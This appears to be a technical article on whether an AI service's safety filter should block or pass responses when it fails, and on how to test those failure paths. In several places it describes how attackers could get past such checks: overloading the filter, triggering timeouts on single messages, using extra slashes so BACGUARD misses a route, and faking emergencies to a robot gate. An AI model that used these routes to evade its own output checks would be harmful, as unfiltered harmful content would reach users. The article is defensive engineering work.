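A filter with no downtime would miss 500 violations. Failing open adds only about 48 to that total, because even a working filter would have missed a few of the 50 that arrive during downtime. Failing closed stops all 50, so the two policies differ by 50 violations.

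### The break-even point

The better policy depends on how bad a violation is compared with a withheld response. Suppose that:

- *v* is the share of responses that violate the policy while the filter is down
- *H* is the average harm from delivering one violation
- *W* is the average cost of withholding one acceptable response.

Failing closed is better if *vH* > (1 − *v*)*W*, or equivalently if

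*H*/*W* > (1 − *v*)/*v*

When *v* is 0.1%, the right-hand side is 999, so a team should block if it considers one violation worse than 999 needlessly withheld responses, and pass otherwise.

The amount of downtime isn't in the formula because doubling it doubles the losses under both policies. A team therefore can't justify failing open by saying its filter is rarely down. Rare outages make the choice less important, but they don't change which policy is better.

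The average harm per violation can be misleading when a few violations are far worse than the rest. Suppose 49 of the 50 violations are insults, each as bad as withholding 20 responses, and the other gives someone working instructions for a serious crime, which the team considers as bad as withholding 100,000. The total harm is 49 × 20 + 100,000 = 100,980, about twice the harm of withholding 49,950 responses, and nearly all of it comes from one response. If separate filters check for insults and dangerous instructions, the team could let responses through when only the insult filter is down and block them whenever the filter for dangerous instructions is down.

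The harm from withholding a response also varies. A program that summarises documents overnight can wait an hour for the filter to recover, so blocking does almost no harm. Someone chatting can ask again after a brief fault, but may give up during a long outage.

### When attackers choose the moment

The figure of 999 assumes that violations are no more common during an outage than at other times. If 10% of the day's 10,000 violating responses occurred while the filter was down, 1,000 of the 50,000 responses would be violations, and the break-even point would fall to 49.

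| Share of responses that violate while the filter is down | Withheld responses per violation stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Shield to Target* that overloading a filter lets unsafe content through if the service fails open and denies service to legitimate users if it fails closed. Attackers therefore still have a reason to overload a filter that fails closed, but they can't get a harmful response by doing so.

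A timeout on one message is more suspicious than an outage that affects everyone. Suppose a healthy filter times out on 0.1% of ordinary messages, and one message in 10,000 comes from someone who has found a way to cause a timeout and get a violating response. Out of 10 million messages a day, about 10,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 of the attacker's would time out. About 9% of these failures would be violations, and the break-even point would be 10. A team that fails open during general outages could still reasonably block a message if the filter fails on it while working for everyone else.

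### The case for passing

The best argument for failing open starts from the risk the team already accepts. When the filter is working, it misses about 500 violations a day, or about one in 20,000 of the responses it approves, and the team runs the service anyway. If the team thought one violation was worse than 20,000 withheld responses, it should shut the service down. Running the service normally but failing closed during outages therefore makes sense only if the team considers one violation as bad as about 1,000 to 20,000 withheld responses.

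That range is narrower for a worse filter. The upper limit is the lower limit divided by the share of violations the filter misses, which is 5% here. If the filter caught only half of all violations, roughly the share Llama Guard 3 caught in Jin and colleagues' test, the range would be about 1,000 to 2,000. A team with such a filter would need an unusually precise estimate of the harm to justify running the service normally but stopping it whenever the filter failed.

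Outages may also lead people to remove the filter. If the imaginary service's owners switched the filter off for good after a week of outages, users would receive 10,000 violations a day instead of about 548. Letting an occasional response through unchecked may be reasonable if it keeps in place a filter that works 99.5% of the time.

Some of the 49,950 withheld responses would have explained a medicine label or helped someone finish urgent work. The model has usually had its own safety training, which *v* already reflects because it includes only the violations that the model produces despite that training.

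Attackers considerably weaken the case for passing responses. If they raise *v* to 2% during outages, the range in which failing closed makes sense becomes 49 to 20,000. Most teams that could justify running the service would then have reason to block.

### What Google chose after two outages

On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control software crashed around the world. It checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds. New code without proper error handling crashed when it read those fields, and customers received 503 errors.

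Google's engineers finished switching off the crashing part of the software within 40 minutes of the start of the outage, but one of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google then promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed.

Failing open is easy to defend for a quota check. If it lasts an hour, some customers may use more than their allowance. Failing open on authorisation could expose one customer's data to another, but Google's promise doesn't distinguish between the two checks.

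Google had a smaller outage on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2026). This raised error rates for 1 hour and 58 minutes, including in products built on Gemini, such as Google's own customer support.

Customers who paid per use mostly received error 429, "Resource Exhausted", which normally suggests too many requests. Those with reserved capacity received error 503. Neither code identifies the filter as the cause, so customers might have wasted time looking for a fault in their own software.

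After this outage, Google promised stricter checks before configuration changes and better alerts. It had promised to make Service Control fail open, but it didn't promise the same for the safety filter. Google may see a missing safety verdict as more serious than a missing quota check, although it doesn't discuss the choice in its report. However, the same platform lets requests through when Model Armor is unreachable.

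### What Cloudflare chose

Cloudflare products responded in different ways to the bad bot-detection file of 18 November 2025. The newer version of its proxy, the software that handles web traffic, returned error pages by accident, because its code assumed the file would be valid.

Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed. Cloudflare reports that users who couldn't authenticate got an error page and never reached the application, while people who had already logged in were unaffected. Its email security service kept delivering messages, but its spam detection was less accurate. Some automatic actions that move suspicious messages also failed, and Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected every affected message.

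During the outage, engineers chose a degraded check over no service. They moved Access and a data storage service to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but smaller effects.

On 5 December, a second outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers had turned off an internal testing tool, and old code then tried to read a result that no longer existed. The missing result resembles the missing fields in earlier examples, but this error blocked legitimate traffic instead of letting content through.

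Cloudflare (2025) responded with a plan to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". If a configuration file was corrupt, the software would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some customers would probably be able to choose whether it failed open or closed. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that the company should not have dropped traffic by default when bot detection failed.

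The finished policy is more selective. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), the software first tries to use the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If it can't, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and bot detection fails open.

A chat service could also fail stale, which means using yesterday's rules when today's file is corrupt. The release gate would have to explicitly accept the older version, and the filter would still have to check every new response.

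The December 2025 plan also suggested giving traffic "a passable classification" if bot detection failed. In a chat service, this would let unchecked content through unnoticed, because an invented score looks just like a real one. Passing the content without a score is safer because it doesn't hide the missing verdict.

### Why bot detection is an imperfect comparison

Cloudflare's and Google's decisions are worth taking seriously because both companies had seen the damage blocking can do. But the checks they discussed mostly protect against harms that are spread over many requests. A website that lets a bot through for ten minutes can still block its later requests, whereas a chat service can't take back instructions that a user has already read.

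When a filter fails, people complain far more about blocked service than about silent approvals. A company that learns mainly from complaints will therefore tend to move towards failing open, even if this increases the total harm it causes.

Cloudflare didn't apply its decision on bots to logins, where a wrong approval lets a stranger in. Its security systems had slowed the repair by blocking staff from tools they needed, and customers without an active session couldn't log in to change their settings. Cloudflare then built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026. A chat service that fails closed similarly needs a way for authorised engineers to repair the filter without relying on it.

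### Two defaults for unknown requests

BACGUARD is a program that stops users of a web application from opening other people's records. It sits in front of the application and uses the application's database to work out who owns each record. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes two ways to handle a route (a type of web address) whose rules the program can't determine.

In its rules-only mode, BACGUARD fails open on these routes to avoid breaking harmless parts of the application. The application may still have its own checks, so passing a request leaves it with the protection it had without BACGUARD. But an attacker can look for addresses that BACGUARD doesn't recognise. In an early test, adding extra slashes to an address made BACGUARD miss the route and treat it as public. Ndebugre fixed this by converting addresses to a standard form before checking them.

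In hybrid mode, BACGUARD sends unresolved routes to a language model, which handled them all correctly in the evaluation. BACGUARD treats a refusal or an unreadable reply as suspicious. Operators can instead fail closed and accept some false alarms until BACGUARD has learned the application's routes.

A fallback that uses a language model can itself cause an overload if too many requests reach it at once. In a test with 300 simultaneous requests, 10% of them needed the model. Those took about 2 seconds each, compared with a median of 27.7 milliseconds for all requests, and the system's capacity fell from 232 requests a second to 42.

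Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, moved its default in the opposite direction. Before it makes a change, it can send it to an outside program, called an admission webhook, for approval. Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* shows that, by default, the old version of the interface made the change even if the webhook failed, while version 1 rejects the change. Version 1 has been available since Kubernetes 1.16, and release 1.22 stopped supporting the old version.

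Developers can still choose the old behaviour, as KEDA, an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running, does for its own checks. *Admission Webhooks*, in KEDA's version 2.13 documentation, explains that by default people can create and update resources while the checker is unavailable, and that anyone who needs the check every time must change the setting.

This division makes sense because a strict general default protects people who never thought about failures, while a developer who knows that a particular check mostly catches configuration mistakes can relax it. A safety filter should likewise be strict by default, since its vendor can't know whether a customer is building a recipe assistant or a chemistry tutor.

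### Between blocking and passing

When the filter's verdict is unknown, a service has several options that are less disruptive than withholding the response and safer than delivering it unchecked.

**Retrying the check** once would reduce the number of responses without a verdict from 50,000 a day to 10,000, if 80% of the imaginary service's failures are momentary. During a full outage, though, retries only add traffic. Three attempts at each check would raise the filter's load from its normal rate of about 116 requests a second to 347, just as it was recovering.

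Google and Cloudflare both had this problem. When Google's software restarted, it overloaded the database it depended on. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and retries slowed the dashboard for nearly an hour after the main repair. The usual remedy is to double the wait after each failed attempt and add a random delay, so that programs don't all retry at the same moment. Google had not done this in Service Control and promised to check its other systems.

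A fallback filter that catches 70% of violations, as in the earlier example, would let through only about 15 of the 50, raising the break-even point from 999 to 3,330. A team whose figure was 2,000 should therefore withhold responses that no filter had checked but deliver those that the fallback approved.

**The service can suspend only its riskier features.** Suppose image uploads and long role-playing conversations make up 20% of traffic but produce 80% of violations. During the filter's downtime, they would account for 10,000 responses and 40 violations, so their break-even point would be 249. For the remaining 40,000 responses, with 10 violations, it would be 3,999. A team whose figure was 1,500 would block everything under a single policy. With a separate policy for each group, it could block only the riskier features and keep serving 80% of its users' requests.

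The server has to separate the two groups without the broken filter. It can use information it already has, such as which feature the user opened. It shouldn't rely on users' descriptions of their own requests, because an attacker would describe a harmful request as safe.

**Human review** suits small numbers of important responses. Reviewing 50,000 responses at 30 seconds each would take about 417 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 52 people. A service that drafts a few hundred letters a day could manage human review, but a chat service could not.

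A chat service that fails open can store the unchecked responses and run them through the filter once the filter recovers, as Cloudflare did with some of its email. This doesn't undo the harm, but the team can delete violating responses from users' histories, look for people who exploited the outage and count how many violations got through. The team would also learn the true value of *v* during outages, which it needs for the break-even formula.

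When a system withholds a response because its safety check isn't working, it should send a prewritten notice that says so and suggests trying again later. A message such as "your request violates our policy" would be false, and might lead users to waste time rewording a harmless question.

**Labeling the unchecked response** helps if the main danger is that the reader will trust a wrong or unsuitable response. For example, a programmer using an internal tool can review unchecked code before running it. A label doesn't help against a reader who wants the harmful content, and that reader learns from it that the filter is down. If another program receives the response, the label must be one the program can't ignore, unlike Azure's error objects, which customers can miss.

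**A team that decides to fail open can limit how long it does so.** If the imaginary service's downtime came as one outage of nearly 44 hours, failing open the whole time would let through about 18,250 violations at the ordinary rate. Failing open for only the first 10 minutes and then failing closed would let through about 69. Attackers would also have less time to notice the outage. The team should also cap the total time per day, because otherwise someone who could crash the filter repeatedly would get a new 10 minutes each time.

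### When refusing is dangerous

For some systems, withholding a response can be more dangerous than letting it through. If a robot arm is pressing on someone's hand and its authorisation software crashes, refusing every command leaves the hand trapped.

AuthGuard-R, the gate that authorises robot actions, fails closed for ordinary work. Chepuri and Srivastava would reject an action after an invalid signature, a missing field, an outdated sensor reading or an error in the gate itself. But they propose authorising a few emergency actions in advance:

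- stop moving
- release dangerous force
- return to a marked safe position
- ask a person for help.

A separate policy would permit the robot's emergency actions only under narrow conditions. If the gate crashes, the robot must not default to carrying out whatever the language model proposed. The emergency actions remain available because people chose them beforehand, so they don't depend on the model's judgement at that moment.

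The conditions matter because attackers can fake emergencies. In one of Chepuri and Srivastava's early tests, the gate accepted an instruction to return to base because the policy didn't require the robot's battery to be low. When they added that condition, the gate rejected the same action. An emergency exception without the right condition could let anyone interrupt the robot's work.

A chat service has a similar problem if a user writes that they are thinking about suicide and the output filter fails before checking the model's response. If the service fails open, the user may get a kind and useful response or a dangerous one. If it fails closed with a blank screen or an error code, the user gets no help, and telling them they broke the rules could be worse.

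The equivalent of the robot's emergency actions is a fixed reply that clinicians have reviewed. It could encourage the user to contact emergency services or someone they trust, and give the number of a crisis line in their country. The server should store the text and numbers locally so that they remain available when other services are down.

Deciding who should receive this reply is harder, because the filter that would detect a crisis may be the one that has failed. A short list of phrases on the server would catch some cases but miss people who describe their situation indirectly. The service can avoid the problem by including a line about urgent help in every notice that a check has failed. Nearly all of the 50,000 daily recipients wouldn't need the line, but it is quick to read.

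This approach also works for other emergencies, such as a suspected overdose or a gas leak. It doesn't replace a good response, because a fixed text can't be adapted to what the user says happened. A service that people often use in emergencies therefore has a stronger reason than most to pay for an independent fallback filter.

### What European law requires

European law doesn't settle whether a failed filter should block responses or let them through. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

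The article therefore offers fail-safe plans as one option and doesn't specify whether they should block content or let it through. It also applies only to high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring, so it doesn't cover most general chat services. A provider of a high-risk system could cite a fallback filter, a fixed reply or a strict gate as part of its case for resilience. It would have a harder time defending a filter that failed open only because nobody had decided what it should do on failure.

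## How can a team test that failures never approve?

A team can break the filter on purpose, which engineers call fault injection, and check that the service delivers nothing without an approval record. Most tests of safety filters instead send harmful and harmless messages through a working filter and compare its verdicts with the correct ones.

The faulty function from earlier would pass such a test, because its mistakes have no effect until something goes wrong. Waiting for a failure isn't practical either. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in messages between AI agents, points out that many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce by watching a live system.

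Some tests pass even when the filter is off. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the AI testing tool Promptfoo, includes a test for harmless prompts that passes if Model Armor reports no violation. The test would also pass if Model Armor were down and Google's platform had skipped the check. The guide warns that a normal reply doesn't prove that screening ran, and advises teams to count skipped checks separately from clean ones.

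A program that calls Model Armor directly gets more information, because the reply includes whether each filter ran as well as what it found. Promptfoo treats the verdict as indeterminate if the overall result is `PARTIAL` or `FAILURE`, or if a filter was skipped.

### Evidence from other software

The best evidence that teams should test error handling separately comes from databases and storage systems. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems, including Cassandra and Redis. They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

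In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error it could have survived but handled it wrongly. The programmers had nearly always foreseen that an error might occur, but had written poor code to handle it, in some cases only a "TODO" comment.

Simple testing or review of the error-handling code would have caught the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the failures, the mistake was trivial, such as a handler that did nothing or only wrote to a log. In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the problem.

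These systems weren't AI services, and the failures were mostly crashes, hangs and lost data rather than wrongful approvals. Some handlers had the opposite fault and shut down a whole cluster of machines over a minor error. The study therefore doesn't show how many safety filters fail open. But Yuan and colleagues could reproduce 77% of the 198 failures with a unit test (a short program that exercises one part of the code), which suggests that a team can find many serious faults without elaborate tools.

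### Which faults to inject, and where

The following list covers the common ways for a check to fail:

| Fault | How to create it |
|---|---|
| Refused connection | Close the filter's network port |
| Slow reply | Delay the reply until just before the time limit, then until well after it |
| Error code | Return status 429, 500 or 503 |
| Truncated or empty reply | Cut a valid approval short, or send blank text with status 200 |
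| Wrong type | Send the verdict as a number, a list or an empty value |
| Missing setting | Delete or misspell one setting at a time |
| Expired key | Give the application credentials that no longer work |
| Process killed midway | Kill the filter during a check, then kill the application just after an approval |

A small program between the application and the filter can produce most of these. It passes messages through unchanged until the test sets it to delay, damage or drop one. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) similarly sits between an AI agent and its tools, so nobody has to change the agent.

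Disconnecting the filter is the easiest test, but it misses failures in which the filter still returns a reply that looks successful. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) replaced tools' results with four kinds of empty or incomplete reply, all of which had status 200 and caused no exception. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which covers fault injection in the cloud software OpenStack, makes the related point that a fault that stops a service from starting tests something different from one that lets it keep running in a bad state.

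Misspelt settings need their own test because a program may ignore a name it doesn't recognise. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with requests containing plausible mistakes. Eleven returned status 200 with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one mistake. In one case, a database ignored a misnamed search condition and counted every record, which inflated the count 691-fold.

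Such a reply doesn't show the problem, so Dip and colleagues sent another query with a different value for the same condition. If the count stayed the same, the database was probably ignoring the condition. This caught 26 of 28 ignored names. A team can test a safety filter the same way by setting its threshold to block everything and sending a soup recipe. If the recipe gets through, the setting has no effect. Switching `fail_on_error` on and off during an injected failure would have shown that some LiteLLM versions accepted this setting for Fiddler's filter but ignored it.

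The team should inject each fault on every route that content can take:

- complete responses
- streamed responses
- messages with attachments
- retries after a dropped connection
- tool calls, such as sending an email
- stored responses that the service reuses.

Testing some routes requires causing a fault at a particular moment. For a streamed response, the tester should let the filter approve the opening segment, make it fail on the next one, and confirm that only the opening segment went out. After killing the application, the tester should restart it and reload the conversation to check whether the saved history contains the unchecked response. Restarts deserve extra attention because 58% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied required some service to start.

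How long a fault lasts also matters. The injector for AI agents' tools can make a fault permanent, temporary or intermittent. A temporary fault tests the retry code, which may correctly send a response after a later check approves it. Eight faults, six routes and three durations make 144 combinations. At 10 seconds each, they would take 24 minutes, so a team could run them all before every release.

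### Check what left the service

The test's pass condition should be the delivery property itself: everything that left the service had a matching approval record. In outline, the test looks like this:

```
 1  for route in routes:
 2      for fault in faults:
 3          service = start_test_copy()
 4          assert delivers_normally(service, route)
 5          inject(fault, service)
 6          send_request(service, route)
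 7          wait_until_idle(service)
 8          assert fault.occurred()
 9          for item in recorder.everything_sent():
10              assert item in prewritten_notices or was_approved(item)
```

`assert` stops the test if the condition after it is false. Line 4 confirms that the route works before the fault, because a service that never delivers anything would otherwise pass. Line 8 confirms that the fault took place. The test stops there if the request never reached the filter, which means the team has found a route that bypasses it. For a missing setting, the test has to restart the service, and it is a good result if the service refuses to start.

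The recorder in line 9 should run outside the service and capture all its network traffic, including emails and phone notifications. In line 10, `was_approved` compares each item with a list of the approvals that the test's filter sent. It shouldn't reuse the release gate's comparison code, because a bug there would affect both the service and the test.

The test can use a harmless model response, because delivering any response without approval is a fault regardless of its content. Harmless text also does no damage if it leaks.

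A weaker test might only check that the service logs an error. The faulty function would pass this test with expired credentials, because it logs the error at line 14 and then returns "allowed". In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Amazon engineers Brooker and Desai recommend comparing a system's behaviour during and after a fault with a precise specification. They report that this catches many more bugs than looking for errors in logs and metrics.

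Whoever writes the expected results should preferably do so before reading the code. Weng and colleagues separated these tasks in their study of AI agents because someone who reads the code first tends to miss the cases it omits. A programmer who has just read the function above might accept "timeout: allowed" as the intended behaviour.

### Generated replies

A program can generate thousands of malformed replies by taking a valid approval and damaging it at random, for example by deleting a field, changing a type, adding a sentence or repeating the verdict with a different value. The team then tests that only a complete, valid approval can produce an approval record. Engineers call this property-based testing, because they specify a rule for all inputs instead of an expected result for each one.

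Truncation is simple enough to test completely. If a valid approval is 120 characters long and ends with a closing bracket, the program can try all 120 truncated versions, from blank text to the version missing only the closing bracket. Each should give an unknown verdict.

The team should add replies that are known to cause trouble:

- "unsafe" and "not safe"
- "SAFE is not how I would describe this"
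- a refusal to discuss the content
- an error message in valid JSON
- an approval for a different response.

The generator also has to produce some undamaged approvals, to catch a parser that rejects everything. It should record the starting number, or seed, of its random choices so that a programmer can repeat a failure exactly. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seeds to give every method it compares the same faults. Amazon's storage engineers also use software that automatically shortens a failing example, according to Brooker and Desai. A programmer might then receive a ten-character reply instead of a page of random text.

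These variations are also useful after a repair. Weng and colleagues wrote patches for 38 exploitable faults and attacked each patched program again. The original attack failed every time, but a variant still worked against three of the patched programs.

### Searching the code for approvals after errors

Some faults are quicker to find by reading the code than by running it. Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a program that searches Java code for error handlers that are empty or only write to a log, contain "TODO" or "FIXME", or shut the system down after catching too broad a range of errors. It found 121 bugs and 379 questionable practices in nine systems, taking less than 15 seconds for each system. Another 115 warnings, 19% of the total, were false alarms.

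Aspirator would probably miss the faults in the example function, even in a Java version. The handler at line 12 isn't empty, because it returns "allowed". The handler at line 13 only logs the error, which counts as empty, but Aspirator ignores an empty handler if the program sets a variable inside the `try` block and tests it immediately afterwards, as the function does with `violations`. This exception reduces false alarms in ordinary software, where the later test usually deals with the error. In the example function, the later test turns the error into an approval.

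A team therefore needs search rules written for its filter. Weng and colleagues suggest flagging error handlers that return an approval and verdicts that the code tests by their opening letters. The earlier examples suggest several more:

- a default branch that approves
- a lookup that substitutes a harmless value for a missing field
- a comparison with "blocked" where the code should require "approve"
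- an error handler that lets the function continue to a line that approves.

Someone then has to read each match, since a search can't tell whether a team chose to fail open.

### An audit of 76 places where errors could vanish

*No Task Fails Every Time*, Shiven Khurdi's August 2026 study of damage by AI agents, includes a good example of such an audit. Khurdi had already found two places where the test software hid errors. In one, the software repeated a failed run up to five times and kept only the last attempt. In the other, it gave the agent an empty result when a tool failed, so the agent never received the error message.

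Khurdi then read 22 files in full to find the rest, classifying every error handler, retry, default value, early exit and timeout by where an error there would become visible. Of the 76 places he listed, 41 stopped the program or left a visible record, 24 were silent, 3 hid the error from the agent but recorded it, and 8 were trivial defaults. Nearly half of the 76 were in his own code, and the others were in software he had adopted.

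Most of the silent places were harmless or had a later safeguard. In four, including the two near misses described earlier, a later change could have caused a silent failure, so he added an assertion to each:

| What could go wrong | Possible result | Assertion added |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a check's server | The software drops the check, and a failure may become a pass | Every name must match a configured server |
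| Missing runs | The program that collects results doesn't notice until a later step | The number of runs must equal the number planned |
| An empty list of runs | The software labels the run as stalled but clean | The list must contain a run |
| A failed request for the list of tools | The agent has no tools, does nothing and counts as clean | The list must contain a tool |

A chat service could use similar assertions. At start-up, it can check that every filter named in its settings exists and that the list of required filters isn't empty. For each response, it can check that it has as many verdicts as required filters.

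Khurdi's fix for the retry bug guards against changes in third-party code. His program sets the number of attempts to one and checks that the third-party software still has that setting. If an update renamed the setting, the program would stop instead of silently going back to five attempts. A team that sets `fail_open` to false in a vendor's product could add the same kind of check.

### Checking every order of events

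Some faults appear only when ordinary events happen in an unusual order. Suppose a service matches filter replies to responses by their order of arrival:

1. The service sends response A to the filter, and the check times out.
2. The model writes response B, and the service sends it to the filter.
3. The filter's late approval of A arrives.
4. The service takes it as the verdict on B and delivers B.

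A test that slows the filter might never produce this sequence, but model checking can find it reliably. An engineer writes a small description of the pipeline's possible states and the steps between them, and a program explores every state those steps can reach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this determines whether the description satisfies a stated rule. Here, the rule is that no state contains a delivered response without an approval of that response. If the rule fails, the program prints the steps that broke it, much like the list above.

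The description given to the checker can be small. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a gate that permits, denies or escalates an AI agent's actions. Its model has three actions, a few policy versions, and a network that is either connected or split. The checker examined all 324 states, including those in which the policy changed while an action was waiting, and found none in which the gate permitted a forbidden action.

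That model is written in TLA+, a mathematical language that Amazon also uses. Brooker and Desai report that many Amazon engineers struggled to learn it, so the company adopted P, in which programmers describe a system as several machines that exchange messages. Amazon also has a tool that compares a running system's logs with its P description. Without such a comparison, a team may prove its design safe and then ship code that doesn't follow it.

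### What testing cannot show

Passing tests give little evidence about faults that nobody thought to inject. In about a third of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the programmers had not anticipated the situation. In one case, a single computer with faulty memory reported that many blocks of data were corrupt. The storage system accepted these reports and marked good data as lost for everyone.

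Real incidents are a useful but incomplete source of faults for testing. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* bases its faults on incidents from 1,774 public software projects. It recommends using these faults to stress-test a system, not to certify it, because people report some kinds of failure more than others.

Random tests leave some uncertainty even about the faults they cover. If 10,000 generated replies produce no wrongful approvals, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (1 − 0.05^(1/10,000)), with 95% confidence. At that rate, the imaginary service, with its 50,000 failed checks a day, would wrongly approve about 15 responses daily. It would still pass the test about one time in 20. The 0.03% limit holds only if real failures resemble the generated ones.

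Model checking covers every case in the description, but nothing outside it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists reasons a verified gate can still be wrong, including stale evidence, defects in the checker and conditions the engineers left out. If the description omits stored responses, the checker can't find a bug in how the service reuses them.

A customer also can't cause a failure inside a vendor's filter, but an Azure customer can imitate the documented error object, under both of its field names, and test how the application reacts. If Microsoft renamed the field again, that test would keep passing on the old format while the application missed the real error.

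These tests can't show that an approval was right. The test above usually replaces the filter with a stand-in that approves whatever the tester tells it to, so a service whose real filter approved everything could pass all 144 combinations. The team still has to send test items through the live filter.
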